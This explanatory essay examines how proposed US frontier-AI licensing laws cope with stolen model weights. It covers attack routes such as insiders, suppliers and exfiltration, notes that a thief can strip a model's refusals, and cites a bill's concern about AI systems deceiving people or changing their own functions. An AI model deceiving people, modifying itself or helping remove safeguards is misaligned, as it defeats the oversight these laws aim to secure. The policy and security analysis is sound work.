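# Licensing frontier AI developers and the problem of stolen model weights

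## What a license controls and how someone comes to hold weights without one

A license for frontier AI would be government permission that a company must obtain before it trains or releases a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. US senators, heads of AI companies and researchers have been proposing such licenses since 2023. The proposals address developers, who buy or rent chips, hire staff and can apply for a license. But a trained model is a computer file, and anyone who gets a copy can run the model without having developed it or applied for a license.

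### Weights and the cost of making them

The file holds the model's weights. A chatbot's model is one very long calculation. The computer turns the user's text into numbers, multiplies and adds them with other numbers, called weights, through many layers, and ends with a prediction of the next fragment of text. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes how the weights start out random, when the system can do nothing useful. Training runs huge amounts of data through the calculation and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the predictions become good. The model's abilities after training depend on the resulting weights.

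The weights of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in July 2026, give a sense of how large these files are. The developer's model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. At roughly four bits each, they would take up about 1.4 trillion bytes, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, puts the actual download at 1.56 terabytes. That fits on a single external drive and takes about twenty minutes to transfer at full speed over a ten-gigabit connection, which is common in data centers. Copying also leaves the original in place, so the owner won't find anything missing.

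The size of the weights helps the defender a little. RAND (2024), an American research organization, notes in a study of how to protect weights that files of several terabytes are easier to monitor than small ones. The model's architecture, the design that the weights fit into, is much smaller, and an engineer can memorize it. A thief who has the weights may be able to work out the architecture from them anyway.

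Training a model costs far more than copying its weights. RAND cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. By July 2026, the most expensive single training run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, around ten times as much as GPT-4's, according to data from the research group Epoch AI charted in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*.

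The cost of a final training run leaves out most of what a developer spends to produce a model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, but only about $500 million of it on the final training runs for models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other development work. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running its models. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, though a good part of that presumably went on serving customers.

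A thief skips all of this, including the failed experiments. According to RAND, the thief then needs only the architecture and enough computing power to run the model. The computing power is a real hurdle. iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3's open weights are here* reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialized chips that do AI calculations, for running Kimi K3. But a buyer can rent such chips, and when the K3 weights came out, Willison found seven providers already offering the model through one marketplace, most of them at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $15 per million of output. Moonshot had released those weights publicly, but a thief with stolen weights and the same hardware would have the technical means to do what these providers did.

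### What a license is

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, point to existing licensing in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking, where a company needs the government's permission to start and must report regularly and follow safety rules to keep it. For AI, they describe two licenses a government could require. A developer would need a deployment license before releasing a model, much as a drug company has to test a drug before selling it. It would need a development license before training, which could require enough security to stop people stealing the model. They thought that only the highest-risk AI activities would justify licensing, and that requiring it for the models of 2023 could have burdened developers out of proportion to the danger.

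Registration is a weaker duty than licensing. A developer tells the government who it is and what it is doing, and need not wait for approval. The two terms overlap in practice. Smith, for example, describes a licensing system as one in which developers "register" with a government body, which then requires them to follow certain practices. If a developer may lawfully begin before the government approves, the duty is registration, whatever the statute calls it.

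Under a liability system, anyone may train and release a model, and whoever causes harm pays for it afterwards. Smith traces the support for licensing to a worry that some harms from advanced AI could be too severe for compensation afterwards to be enough. Fines have a similar limit, since a regulator imposes them only after somebody has broken a rule.

A software license is private permission from the owner of some software to its users, unlike a license issued by a government. Kimi K3's license, for example, requires a company to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if the company sells hosted access to models and its group takes in more than $20 million over twelve months. Ignoring this requirement puts the company in dispute with Moonshot, but doesn't by itself break a licensing law.

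A government license depends on someone applying for it, which makes stolen weights a problem for licensing. Officials can refuse an application, attach conditions to it, inspect the premises, fine the holder or revoke the license, but each step requires knowing who the person is and where to find them. The penalties also work mostly on people with something to lose. Anderljung and colleagues discuss sanctions that include publishing violators' names and shutting them out of the market. These should worry a company with customers and investors, but someone who has never given a name and doesn't plan to sell anything openly can ignore both.

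### Where a copy can leave

Tarn, an invented company, wants to train a frontier model. It has no data center, so it rents chips from a cloud provider. In Smith's example of how licensing might work in such a case, Microsoft would need one license for the data center, and OpenAI would need a second to train a model there and a third to release it. Tarn's cloud provider has the first license and Tarn has the second, so Tarn begins training.

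Training goes on for weeks or months. The training software saves the weights at intervals so that a crash doesn't destroy the whole run, and each saved copy is a usable model. The late ones are nearly as good as the finished product. An attacker who gets into the cluster at this stage can steal one. Smith describes a version of this case, in which a competing country readily steals a model trained on a cluster with serious security holes. Tarn's model would then have an unlicensed holder (a person, firm or state that has the weights without the license the law would require of the developer) before Tarn had applied to release it. A rule that starts at release would come too late for this copy, and Anderljung and colleagues use the risk of early theft as an argument for development licenses.

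Once training ends, Tarn's researchers test the model and fine-tune it, which means training it a bit further on narrower data, and other employees start using it in their work. The danger at this stage is that an insider steals the weights. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, who differed widely over what the strongest attackers can do but generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. An employee might take a bribe or give in to extortion, and some people might apply for a job in order to steal. Tarn can reduce this risk because most staff never need to read the weights file. They can work through an interface that gives them the model's answers without access to the weights.

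Tarn then gets its deployment license and opens the model to paying customers through an API, a connection that lets a customer's software send in text and get text back. Customers don't receive the weights. The servers that answer them do have to hold the weights, though, and those servers have to stay online, so Tarn can't simply put every copy in a vault with no network cable. RAND counts 38 ways of getting at weights, and most of them are less exotic than the word "espionage" suggests: software that nobody updated, a password that someone gave away, equipment from a supplier whom an attacker got to first. One of its examples is a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. (Military takeover is on the list too.)

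The last way weights can leave Tarn is through a partner. Suppose a large bank wants to run the model on its own machines for privacy, and Tarn agrees to deliver the weights. That copy is then about as safe as the bank's network and staff make it. RAND treats this arrangement as a separate environment with its own security needs. A licensing law would have to do the same, since conditions that bind only Tarn do little about a careless administrator at the bank.

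### Who ends up with the copy

RAND ranks attackers by strength, from amateurs to the best state agencies, to work out how much defense a company needs. It puts disgruntled employees in the same class as world-renowned criminal hacker groups because robust protection against either takes a comparable level of investment. The grouping makes sense for a security team, but the two pose very different legal problems, because the police can find the employee more easily. For a license regime, the important questions are whether the state can identify whoever holds the weights, and whether its courts and officials can then act against them.

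By that standard there are four kinds of unlicensed holder. The easiest to deal with legally is a domestic insider or firm that the authorities can identify, such as an engineer who kept a copy after leaving Tarn, or a domestic rival who bought one from that engineer. An anonymous criminal group is harder, because it could be operating nearby without anyone knowing. It may want the model for fraud or hacking, or to sell it on.

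A foreign company usually has a name, an office and products, and it may depend on American suppliers or customers, but it is outside the licensing regulator's ordinary reach. A foreign state is even harder to reach because it controls the courts and police that would have to act against it. It is also likely to be the most capable thief of the four. RAND cites 2023 testimony in which Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers.

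Anderljung and colleagues call criminals and adversary governments "unregulable actors." That is probably close to right for licensing alone, but a government may have some power over the ex-employee and the foreign company.

Copies can also move from one kind of holder to another. An engineer might sell the weights to a criminal group, which then sells them to a company abroad, and each seller keeps a copy. The company that runs the model may never have broken into anything, which makes it harder to say what it has done wrong.

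Two other ways of getting a model's abilities look a bit like theft. The first is downloading an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights so that anyone can run it on their own infrastructure (Leung, 2026, *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*). Guarding any particular copy is then pointless, though a license could still have stopped the publication, because the publisher is an identifiable developer. The second is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. This produces an imitation with its own weights, so a firm can do it without ever holding the original file. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that three US agencies accused six China-based firms of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale.

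Governments sometimes regulate people who possess something dangerous, as well as those who make it. Anderljung and colleagues cite the US Federal Select Agent Program, under which most people who possess, use or transfer certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must register, go through security checks and accept inspections. A law on model weights could work the same way. But a laboratory that registers its anthrax is willing to comply, while someone with Tarn's model on a stolen drive has no reason to register it or apply for a license.

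## Who must apply for a license under the proposals made since 2023

An engineer who leaves Tarn with a copy of its model breaks a licensing law only if that law covers people who hold a model they did not make. Most American proposals since 2023 impose duties on companies that "develop" or "train" models, and someone who copies a file does neither. A few use broader words such as "person," and whether they cover the engineer depends on which acts they forbid. Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December 2026, so the wording could still change.

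### From testimony to bills

In May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, recommended in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023) that the government consider "licensing or registration requirements for development and release" of models above some threshold of capability. The recommendation left open whether a company would have to wait for approval. Altman wanted a range of experts and organizations to help write the safety standards and keep them current, and he asked policymakers to think about how licensing could work across borders.

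OpenAI CEO Sam Altman treated preventing the theft of model weights as the company's responsibility. He told the senators that OpenAI kept the weights of its most powerful models within the company and its partner Microsoft, in part to protect its intellectual property, but he didn't propose making this a condition of the license.

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, came closer to addressing theft in his July 2023 testimony, when he urged the US to secure the AI supply chain, including the models on companies' servers. He also argued that new models should have to pass safety tests before release, with outside testers and government security experts taking part. If failing the tests blocks release, this requirement is in effect a deployment license.

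In September 2023 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told a Senate subcommittee that he supported licensing for advanced AI. A few days earlier the subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, had published a framework for a law. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington, the framework would have an independent body run the licensing and audit companies that seek a license. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, welcomed the direction but noted that licensing firms properly requires first defining safety, responsibility and harm.

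Four other senators, Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King, published a narrower framework in April 2024 that covered only extreme biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks. A developer would notify the government before training a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and would need a license to release it. The license might allow open release of a low-risk model but restrict a riskier one to vetted customers. Companies selling or renting out large amounts of computing hardware would also have reporting duties.

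Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, recalls that Altman proposed a new federal agency in 2023 to license and audit models. In May 2025 he instead asked senators for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down," and hardly mentioned safety. Some of the difference comes from the occasion, since the 2025 hearing was about competing with China. But a later Associated Press report in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), counts Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk among the industry leaders at odds with President Trump, who has resisted their recent calls for more government oversight.

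Hawley and Blumenthal followed up in 2025 with a bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, it would require developers above a computing threshold to submit their models to a Department of Energy testing program before putting them on the market. Senator Marsha Blackburn later included a similar program in a much larger draft. Her office's contents list includes an advanced AI evaluation program and an obligation to take part, alongside titles on children's safety and other matters.

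Three more proposals followed in 2026. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows that the bill went to two House committees the same day. In September, Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a draft that would let the government block the release of an unsafe model, according to Reuters reporting summarized in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Later that month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the most sweeping of the three, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described the bill as not yet numbered. The Associated Press considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled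 Congress.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei wants Congress to require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and give the government power to block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. These measures depend on the developer being a company that evaluators can enter.

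The proposals in Congress differ more than the common label "licensing" suggests:

| Proposal | Who must act | What triggers the duty | Stage | Main conditions | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework (2023) | Companies developing models | A "sophisticated general-purpose" model | Left open | License from an independent body, audits | No figure |
| Romney, Reed, Moran and King (2024) | Developers; sellers of large amounts of computing | More than 10²⁶ operations, plus broad ability or certain dangerous purposes | Notice before training, license before release | Safeguards against theft, evaluation for extreme risks | No figure |
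| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (2025) | Covered developers | More than 10²⁶ operations | Before deployment | Federal testing, with code, data and weights on request | At least $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Entities that trained a frontier model or started to | More than 10²⁶ operations, then revenue and spending | Development, deployment and internal use | Registration, published safety plan, audits, incident reports | Up to $1 million a day per violation; up to $10 million for defying an emergency order |
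| Senate draft (2026) | Developers | The most advanced capabilities | Release | Design with the goal of preventing catastrophe | No text published |
| Sanders–Casar bill (2026) | "Person or entity" for the ban; companies for the charter | Capability for the ban; 10²⁵ operations or more for advanced AI | Before development and again before deployment | A charter, plans, final approval | Up to 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" |

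Only some of these proposals would create licenses in the strict sense. The Sanders–Casar charter is a license because a company would have to wait for the department's approval. The FRONTIER Act mostly requires registration. The largest developers would file papers and carry on unless the government stopped them. The Act would have the Commerce Department license only the independent organizations that audit these developers.

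### What sets off the duty

Before the model exists, a regulator must decide whether Tarn needs a development license. Nobody can test an untrained model, so a capability threshold would depend on a forecast. This is less of a problem for the Senate draft, which applies to models with the most advanced capabilities, because it concerns their release.

Computing is easier to predict, because it equals the number of chips multiplied by the useful operations each performs per second and by the number of seconds they run. If Tarn rents 20,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the cluster performs 8 × 10¹⁸ a second and passes 10²⁶ after about 145 days. It would pass the 10²⁵ threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill after about two weeks. Tarn and its cloud provider can both do this calculation before they sign a contract, and an official can check it later against the provider's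 invoice.

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues offered 10²⁶ operations as an example of a workable threshold, using computing as a rough proxy for danger. American drafts have mostly kept that number. It can become too high as developers learn to get more from the same amount of computing, or too low as models that once looked frightening become ordinary.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires officials to review its thresholds at least every two years, taking account of better algorithms and hardware, but only lets them raise the thresholds. If somebody works out how to train a dangerous model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, Congress would have to change the law to cover it. The bill counts fine-tuning and other later training as well as the original run, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by splitting the work into pieces.

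In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating the largest developers rather than individual models. Regulators could identify these developers by, for instance, how much they spend on AI research and development. Many of the risks at such a company depend on its conduct, such as how it guards its weights or what its staff do with a system before release, rather than on any single model. A spending threshold also exempts universities and small firms, and when training methods change, it remains suitable for longer than a threshold based on the number of operations used in training.

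The FRONTIER Act combines the two approaches. Any entity that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier developer" and has basic duties. It becomes a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates have taken in more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. The thresholds for a "very large" one are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Each tier also carries the duties of those below it, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

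A company must meet both the revenue test and the spending test to move to a higher tier. So a laboratory could spend $12 billion of investors' money on training, sell nothing, and stay in the lowest tier as long as its affiliates also earned little. It would not have to register, undergo the audit, or publish a safety plan with measures to protect its weights. That seems like a mistake, since a laboratory with no customers can still train a model whose weights are worth stealing.

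Whether a licensing rule is based on the model or the company also matters for theft. A stolen copy of Tarn's model is still a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the thief does not acquire Tarn's revenue or research budget. A rule based on spending therefore does not cover the copy, while a rule based on the model's training could in principle apply to a new holder, but only if the law also put a duty on that holder.

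Counting the thief's own computing wouldn't help. A thief running the model on 64 chips, the minimum Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3, at the same useful speed as Tarn's would need about 124 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. Even then, the thief would have only used the model, not trained one.

### Before training, before release, or both

Gregory Smith proposes three licenses, and Anderljung and colleagues describe two. Both sets include a license required before training and another required before release. The Romney group's framework covers similar stages, from hardware to deployment, but would require only notice before training. Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes two approvals for the largest AI projects, one before large-scale training and one before deployment, with monitoring afterwards.

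*Certified Safe* also rates the enforcement problem as shallow for unsanctioned development and deep for unsanctioned deployment. That is plausible for a company trying to evade the rules. Training a model above the threshold takes a building full of chips running for months, which the chip seller, the landlord and the power company will all notice. Running a finished model takes a small fraction of that computing power. Someone who steals the weights doesn't need to train the model, so the easier part of enforcement, the check before training, never applies to them.

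The 2025 Hawley–Blumenthal bill restricts deployment but not training. Because its definition of deployment concerns access outside the developer's custody, a developer could train a model, keep it for months and use it internally without triggering the ban. During that time, a thief could steal the model's checkpoints from the developer's servers.

The testing program might even increase the risk of theft. Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a summary of the bill, notes that developers would have to hand over whatever the program requests, including weights, training data and code. If the department took its own copy of the weights, they could be stolen from there too. Inspecting them on the developer's premises would avoid much of that risk but make the inspectors somewhat less independent.

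Roll Call reports that a bill from Sanders and Casar would require a firm to submit its plans to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before development and get final approval before public deployment. Nobody could continue work on advanced systems until the department had its staff and rules. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, puts the threshold for the pause at 10²⁵ operations and adds that any company building or selling advanced AI would then need a charter.

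The FRONTIER Act covers the early stages of development through disclosure requirements. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file that lists the company's name, addresses, main owners and contacts. About every three months, it must also send the government a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models. These requirements cover the period that the 2025 bill leaves out, but developers do not have to apply for permission, so officials cannot refuse it.

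Instead, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a developer's training, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This means, roughly, a model that might soon contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could later go to court.

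A developer that needs a license must wait for approval, whereas an emergency order depends on the government noticing the danger. The difference may be small in practice for a careful company, but it matters if officials learn about a dangerous model only after someone has copied it.

### What a developer has to do, and what happens if it doesn't

Altman's 2023 testimony mentions testing models inside and outside the company before release and publishing the results. Under the FRONTIER Act, a later proposal, every frontier developer would also publish a report when it deploys a new model, describing the model's intended uses, its restrictions and any assessment of catastrophic risk. Large developers would also have to write and follow a public safety plan that covers how they secure their weights, and pay for a yearly independent audit. For very large developers, a licensed verifier would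 report at least every six months and have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary.

The bill treats the theft of weights as a "critical safety incident." A developer must report a theft within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it happened, so the duty doesn't apply to thefts the developer hasn't discovered. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell law enforcement within 24 hours. Members of the public can report incidents too, so a cloud engineer who recognizes a model running on the wrong servers could report it.

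Legisletter gives the fine in the 2025 bill as at least $1 million for each day of violation, whereas most of the FRONTIER Act's figures are maximums. A developer that breaks the FRONTIER Act's transparency and reporting rules risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation per day. Failing to register costs $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. For a company that only just qualifies as large, with $1 billion of AI spending over three years, that is about 1 percent of its annual AI spending. A company that strongly wanted secrecy might pay it, though its other violations would soon cost much more.

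Violating an emergency order carries a heavier fine, up to $10 million per violation per day. Anyone who willfully violates the order, or gets someone else to violate it, faces up to 10 years in prison.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* has the harshest penalties. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, people would face up to 20 years in prison and entities would face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the company. They compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Dissolution is a serious threat to a firm with shareholders, but a criminal group with no legal existence can't be dissolved. Only the prison term would work against thieves, and they would first have to be brought before a court.

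### Whether the words cover someone who trained nothing

The 2023 Blumenthal–Hawley framework is the easiest of these proposals to apply to stolen weights. Inside Privacy quotes its rule on coverage: "[c]ompanies developing sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models should be required to register." An engineer who has stolen weights would not have to register, because an engineer is not a company and has not developed a model. A rival company that buys the weights would not have to register for that purchase, because it has not developed the model either. The framework addresses the movement of models in a separate provision, which calls for export controls and sanctions to keep advanced models from adversary nations.

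The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier developer as an entity that "has trained, or initiated the training of," a frontier model. Tarn meets this definition as soon as it starts its training run, but the engineer who later copies the weights doesn't, because copying a model isn't training it.

The answer is less clear if the holder trains the stolen model a little further. Suppose a criminal group buys Tarn's weights and fine-tunes them for fraud. The bill counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning, so the total for the group's modified model is more than 10²⁶ operations. A government lawyer could argue that the group has trained a frontier model. The group's lawyer would answer that a developer must have trained the model using more than the threshold amount of computing, and that the group used a tiny fraction of it. The defense's reading seems more natural. A court might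 also hesitate to adopt the government's reading because it would make any start-up that adapts a large enough open-weight model a frontier developer.

Even if the government wins, the criminal group would probably be in the lowest tier and not have to register, because it is unlikely to have spent $1 billion on AI development. Its main duties would be to publish a transparency report before offering the fraud model to other people, and to notify the Commerce Department if anyone steals the model.

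Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an emergency order against Tarn's model also applies to versions made by modifying its weights and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, which would include distilled models.

The order binds only the developer, its affiliates, their successors and assigns, and anyone who knows of the order and "acts in concert or participation" with them. That would probably include a bank that received the weights from Tarn and kept running them with Tarn's help, or a company that bought Tarn's business. A thief acts against Tarn, and doesn't become its legal successor by stealing a file. The order could therefore describe the stolen copy precisely and still not require its holder to switch it off.

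The definition of catastrophic risk is also limited to what a frontier developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a model might lead to. "Storage" could cover a company that keeps a dangerous model on badly protected servers. The thief's own plans for the model don't count unless the thief is also a developer.

The bill uses a broader definition of AI developer for overriding state laws, one that includes an entity that "builds, designs, codes, produces, trains, or owns" a model. Rep. Trahan's office names frontier-safety statutes in California, New York and Illinois as the main targets. The drafters evidently could write a definition that extended beyond training, and they used it to limit what states may require. Even that definition wouldn't clearly include a thief, who possesses the file but doesn't own it. States would keep their generally applicable laws, including criminal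 law, and a case against the engineer would have to start with those.

The 2025 Hawley–Blumenthal bill, as congress.wiki reproduces it, defines deployment as a covered developer releasing, selling or otherwise giving access to an advanced AI system outside the developer's custody. An engineer who stole a model and sold access to it would therefore be deploying it only if the engineer counted as a covered developer. Legisletter's account makes the bill seem broader, because it says "no person" may deploy such a system without complying, which would include a thief. On either reading, the ban doesn't cover an engineer who runs the model privately, because no one else is given access.

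The Sanders and Casar proposal comes closest to covering the thief. Their summary says "no person or entity may develop or deploy" superintelligent systems, and the penalties apply to any person or entity that tries to get around the rules. It does not require that the person trained the model. If Tarn had built a superintelligence and the criminal group offered it to customers, the group would be deploying it in the ordinary sense of the word. If the group only kept the file on a drive, it would be neither developing nor deploying it. Whether private use counts depends on how broadly a court reads "deploy."

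The number of stolen models this ban would cover depends on what counts as superintelligence. The sponsors' definition includes systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second part matters for theft because a holder could otherwise argue that the model was harmless when it left the developer. Roll Call adds that the bill would ban systems with "precursor" characteristics, such as helping to design weapons, deceiving people or changing their own functions. By that description, the ban might well cover some models that companies already have. Stan instead describes a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign to watch for.

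Companies that build or sell advanced AI below that level would need a charter. This includes a firm that sold access to a stolen model, even if it had never trained one itself. A firm that used the stolen model only for its own research would not need a charter, because it wouldn't be building or selling it. The new department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. This power applies to the system regardless of who has it, so it is one of the few in these proposals that would cover a stolen copy, though officials would still have to find the copy.

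Less is certain about the Senate draft. According to Stan, the extent of the government's power was still under discussion in September. The draft would require AI developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, but this duty of care may not cover a thief, who doesn't design the product. Officials could block a release only if they heard about it in time.

Lawmakers could easily draft a law to close the gap. It could forbid anyone to "possess or operate" a frontier model without a license, much as the rules on dangerous pathogens cover laboratories that only store them. Lawmakers would then have to decide what to do about everyone who has downloaded an open-weight model of the same size. They may have preferred to avoid that decision, which they can do by licensing only "developers".

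### What happens to the conditions when a copy gets out

Suppose Tarn has a license and obeys every condition in it. The bank receives one copy of Tarn's model under contract, and the criminal group steals another. A licensing law can cover the bank's copy by requiring Tarn to pass its duties on to the bank, or by requiring the bank to have its own license. Either approach could work quite well, because the bank is easy to find and regulators already inspect it.

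Many safeguards don't work on the stolen copy because they depend on users reaching the model through Tarn. Altman told the Senate that OpenAI offers its most capable models through its own services partly so that it can watch for misuse and act on it. Tarn can't monitor the criminal group this way because the group doesn't use its service. Researchers have also found that someone who holds a model's weights can remove its refusals, so the group could remove any that stop the model from helping with fraud.

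Some of the work done for the license is still useful after the theft. If Tarn's testers found that the model could break into a certain kind of network, the government knows roughly what the thieves can now do and whom to warn.

| License condition | Copy at the bank | Stolen copy |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Works if the bank runs the version that Tarn tested | Partly: the results still show what the model can do, but not whether it will refuse |
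| Monitoring of users | Works only if the bank does the monitoring | Fails: no requests pass through Tarn |
| Incident reports | Works if the contract or the law makes the bank report | Works for the theft itself, once Tarn discovers it; fails for what the thief does next |
| Shutdown duties | Works if the order binds the bank | Fails: Tarn's customers lose the model and the thief keeps it |
| Security | Works if the bank meets the same standard | Too late for this copy, though it can protect the remaining copies and the next model |

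## Security duties as a condition of the license

Security duties address theft more directly than any other license condition. Under a development license, the regulator can refuse a developer permission to train a model until the developer has protected the machines that will hold the weights. Protection is then in place before there are any weights to steal, whereas security added after a theft does nothing about the stolen copy.

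### From the standard to suspension

The regulator first has to decide what counts as protected. It could list required measures, or it could set a required result, such as keeping the weights out of reach of a criminal group, and leave the engineering to the developer. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) weighs this choice for frontier AI regulation in general. Specific rules give companies more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with broad principles under close supervision and adding rules over time, partly because they think regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. This approach suits weight security fairly well, since attackers can read detailed rules and plan around them.

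Inspectors would visit before training starts to check where copies of the weights will be stored, who can read them, and whether a hired team can get a dummy file of the same size out of the building. They would also have to look beyond the data center. RAND recounts that the breach of the password manager LastPass began on an employee's personal computer, through a flaw in media software that had been fixable for more than two years.

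Passing a security check in January is weak evidence that Tarn will be secure in May, because by then it will have hired people, installed software and made new copies of the weights. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommends placing government auditors inside companies whose systems matter for national security, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants, and having officials interview employees regularly. Interviews might reveal problems that no document would, such as engineers sharing a login to save time.

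If weights get out, Tarn has to report it, and the regulator can suspend the license until Tarn has fixed the weakness. But a company that expects to lose its license for reporting a theft has a reason not to look for one. A sensible law would punish concealment much more heavily than the breach, and end the suspension soon after the company fixes the weakness.

### RAND's attackers and levels

The most detailed candidate for a standard is RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, the 2024 study behind the count of 38 attack routes. It sorts the routes into nine groups:

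- running unauthorized code
- using stolen or guessed credentials
- breaking the access control system
- going around that system, for instance to a forgotten second copy
- attacks specific to AI
- eavesdropping or reaching into isolated networks
- physical entry
- suppliers
- people, through bribes, extortion or planted job candidates

Experts helped score each route from 1 to 5 for five classes of attacker. Each score is the estimated likelihood that a single operation using that route would succeed against an average tech company with basic security. Eight routes scored 1 for the three weaker classes but higher for at least one of the two strongest, which are state operations. A company that prepares only for criminals may therefore have overlooked these eight routes.

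Each of the five security levels corresponds to one of the five classes of attacker. A protective measure generally belongs to the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use the route it blocks.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try everyone at random | Multifactor login, access logs, ordinary commercial security products |
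| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attacks | Weights only on servers, encryption keys in a managed system, outside reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Few people with access, interfaces that make copying hard, two independent layers of defense |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers, who can each run more than 100 a year | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four layers |
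| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states, which run only a handful | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for top-secret material, eight layers |

SL4 includes a hardware limit on how fast data can leave a data center. At full speed, a thief could copy out the Kimi K3 weights in about twenty minutes. At a thousandth of that speed, the theft would take two weeks, and somebody may notice. RAND's interviewees argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and almost no burden on legitimate users, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

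RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. It thought that reaching SL5 would probably require help from national security agencies, and that some of the work could take years. It also did not believe that off-the-shelf products could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Its definition of SL5 is also cautious, requiring only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most operations by such a state.

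The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more at each higher level. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever much hinder the best state hackers. RAND also warns that its lists are not a complete standard or a compliance regime. A regulator could therefore adopt RAND's classes of attacker more safely than its checklists, though the uncontroversial SL2 measures would probably do no harm as fixed rules.

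### Where the leading companies stand

In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3, but *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied the two companies' practices, also told the *Financial Times* that neither fully reaches SL3.

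Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection is fair when applied to the exact rating, since an outsider can't easily check how many people can read the weights. It matters less to whether Anthropic could stop state attackers, because the company had already conceded that point. In an August 2026 risk report, as Faisal describes it, Anthropic judged its security inadequate for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. Its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers using new chains of zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker). Anthropic added that no frontier developer meets that bar.

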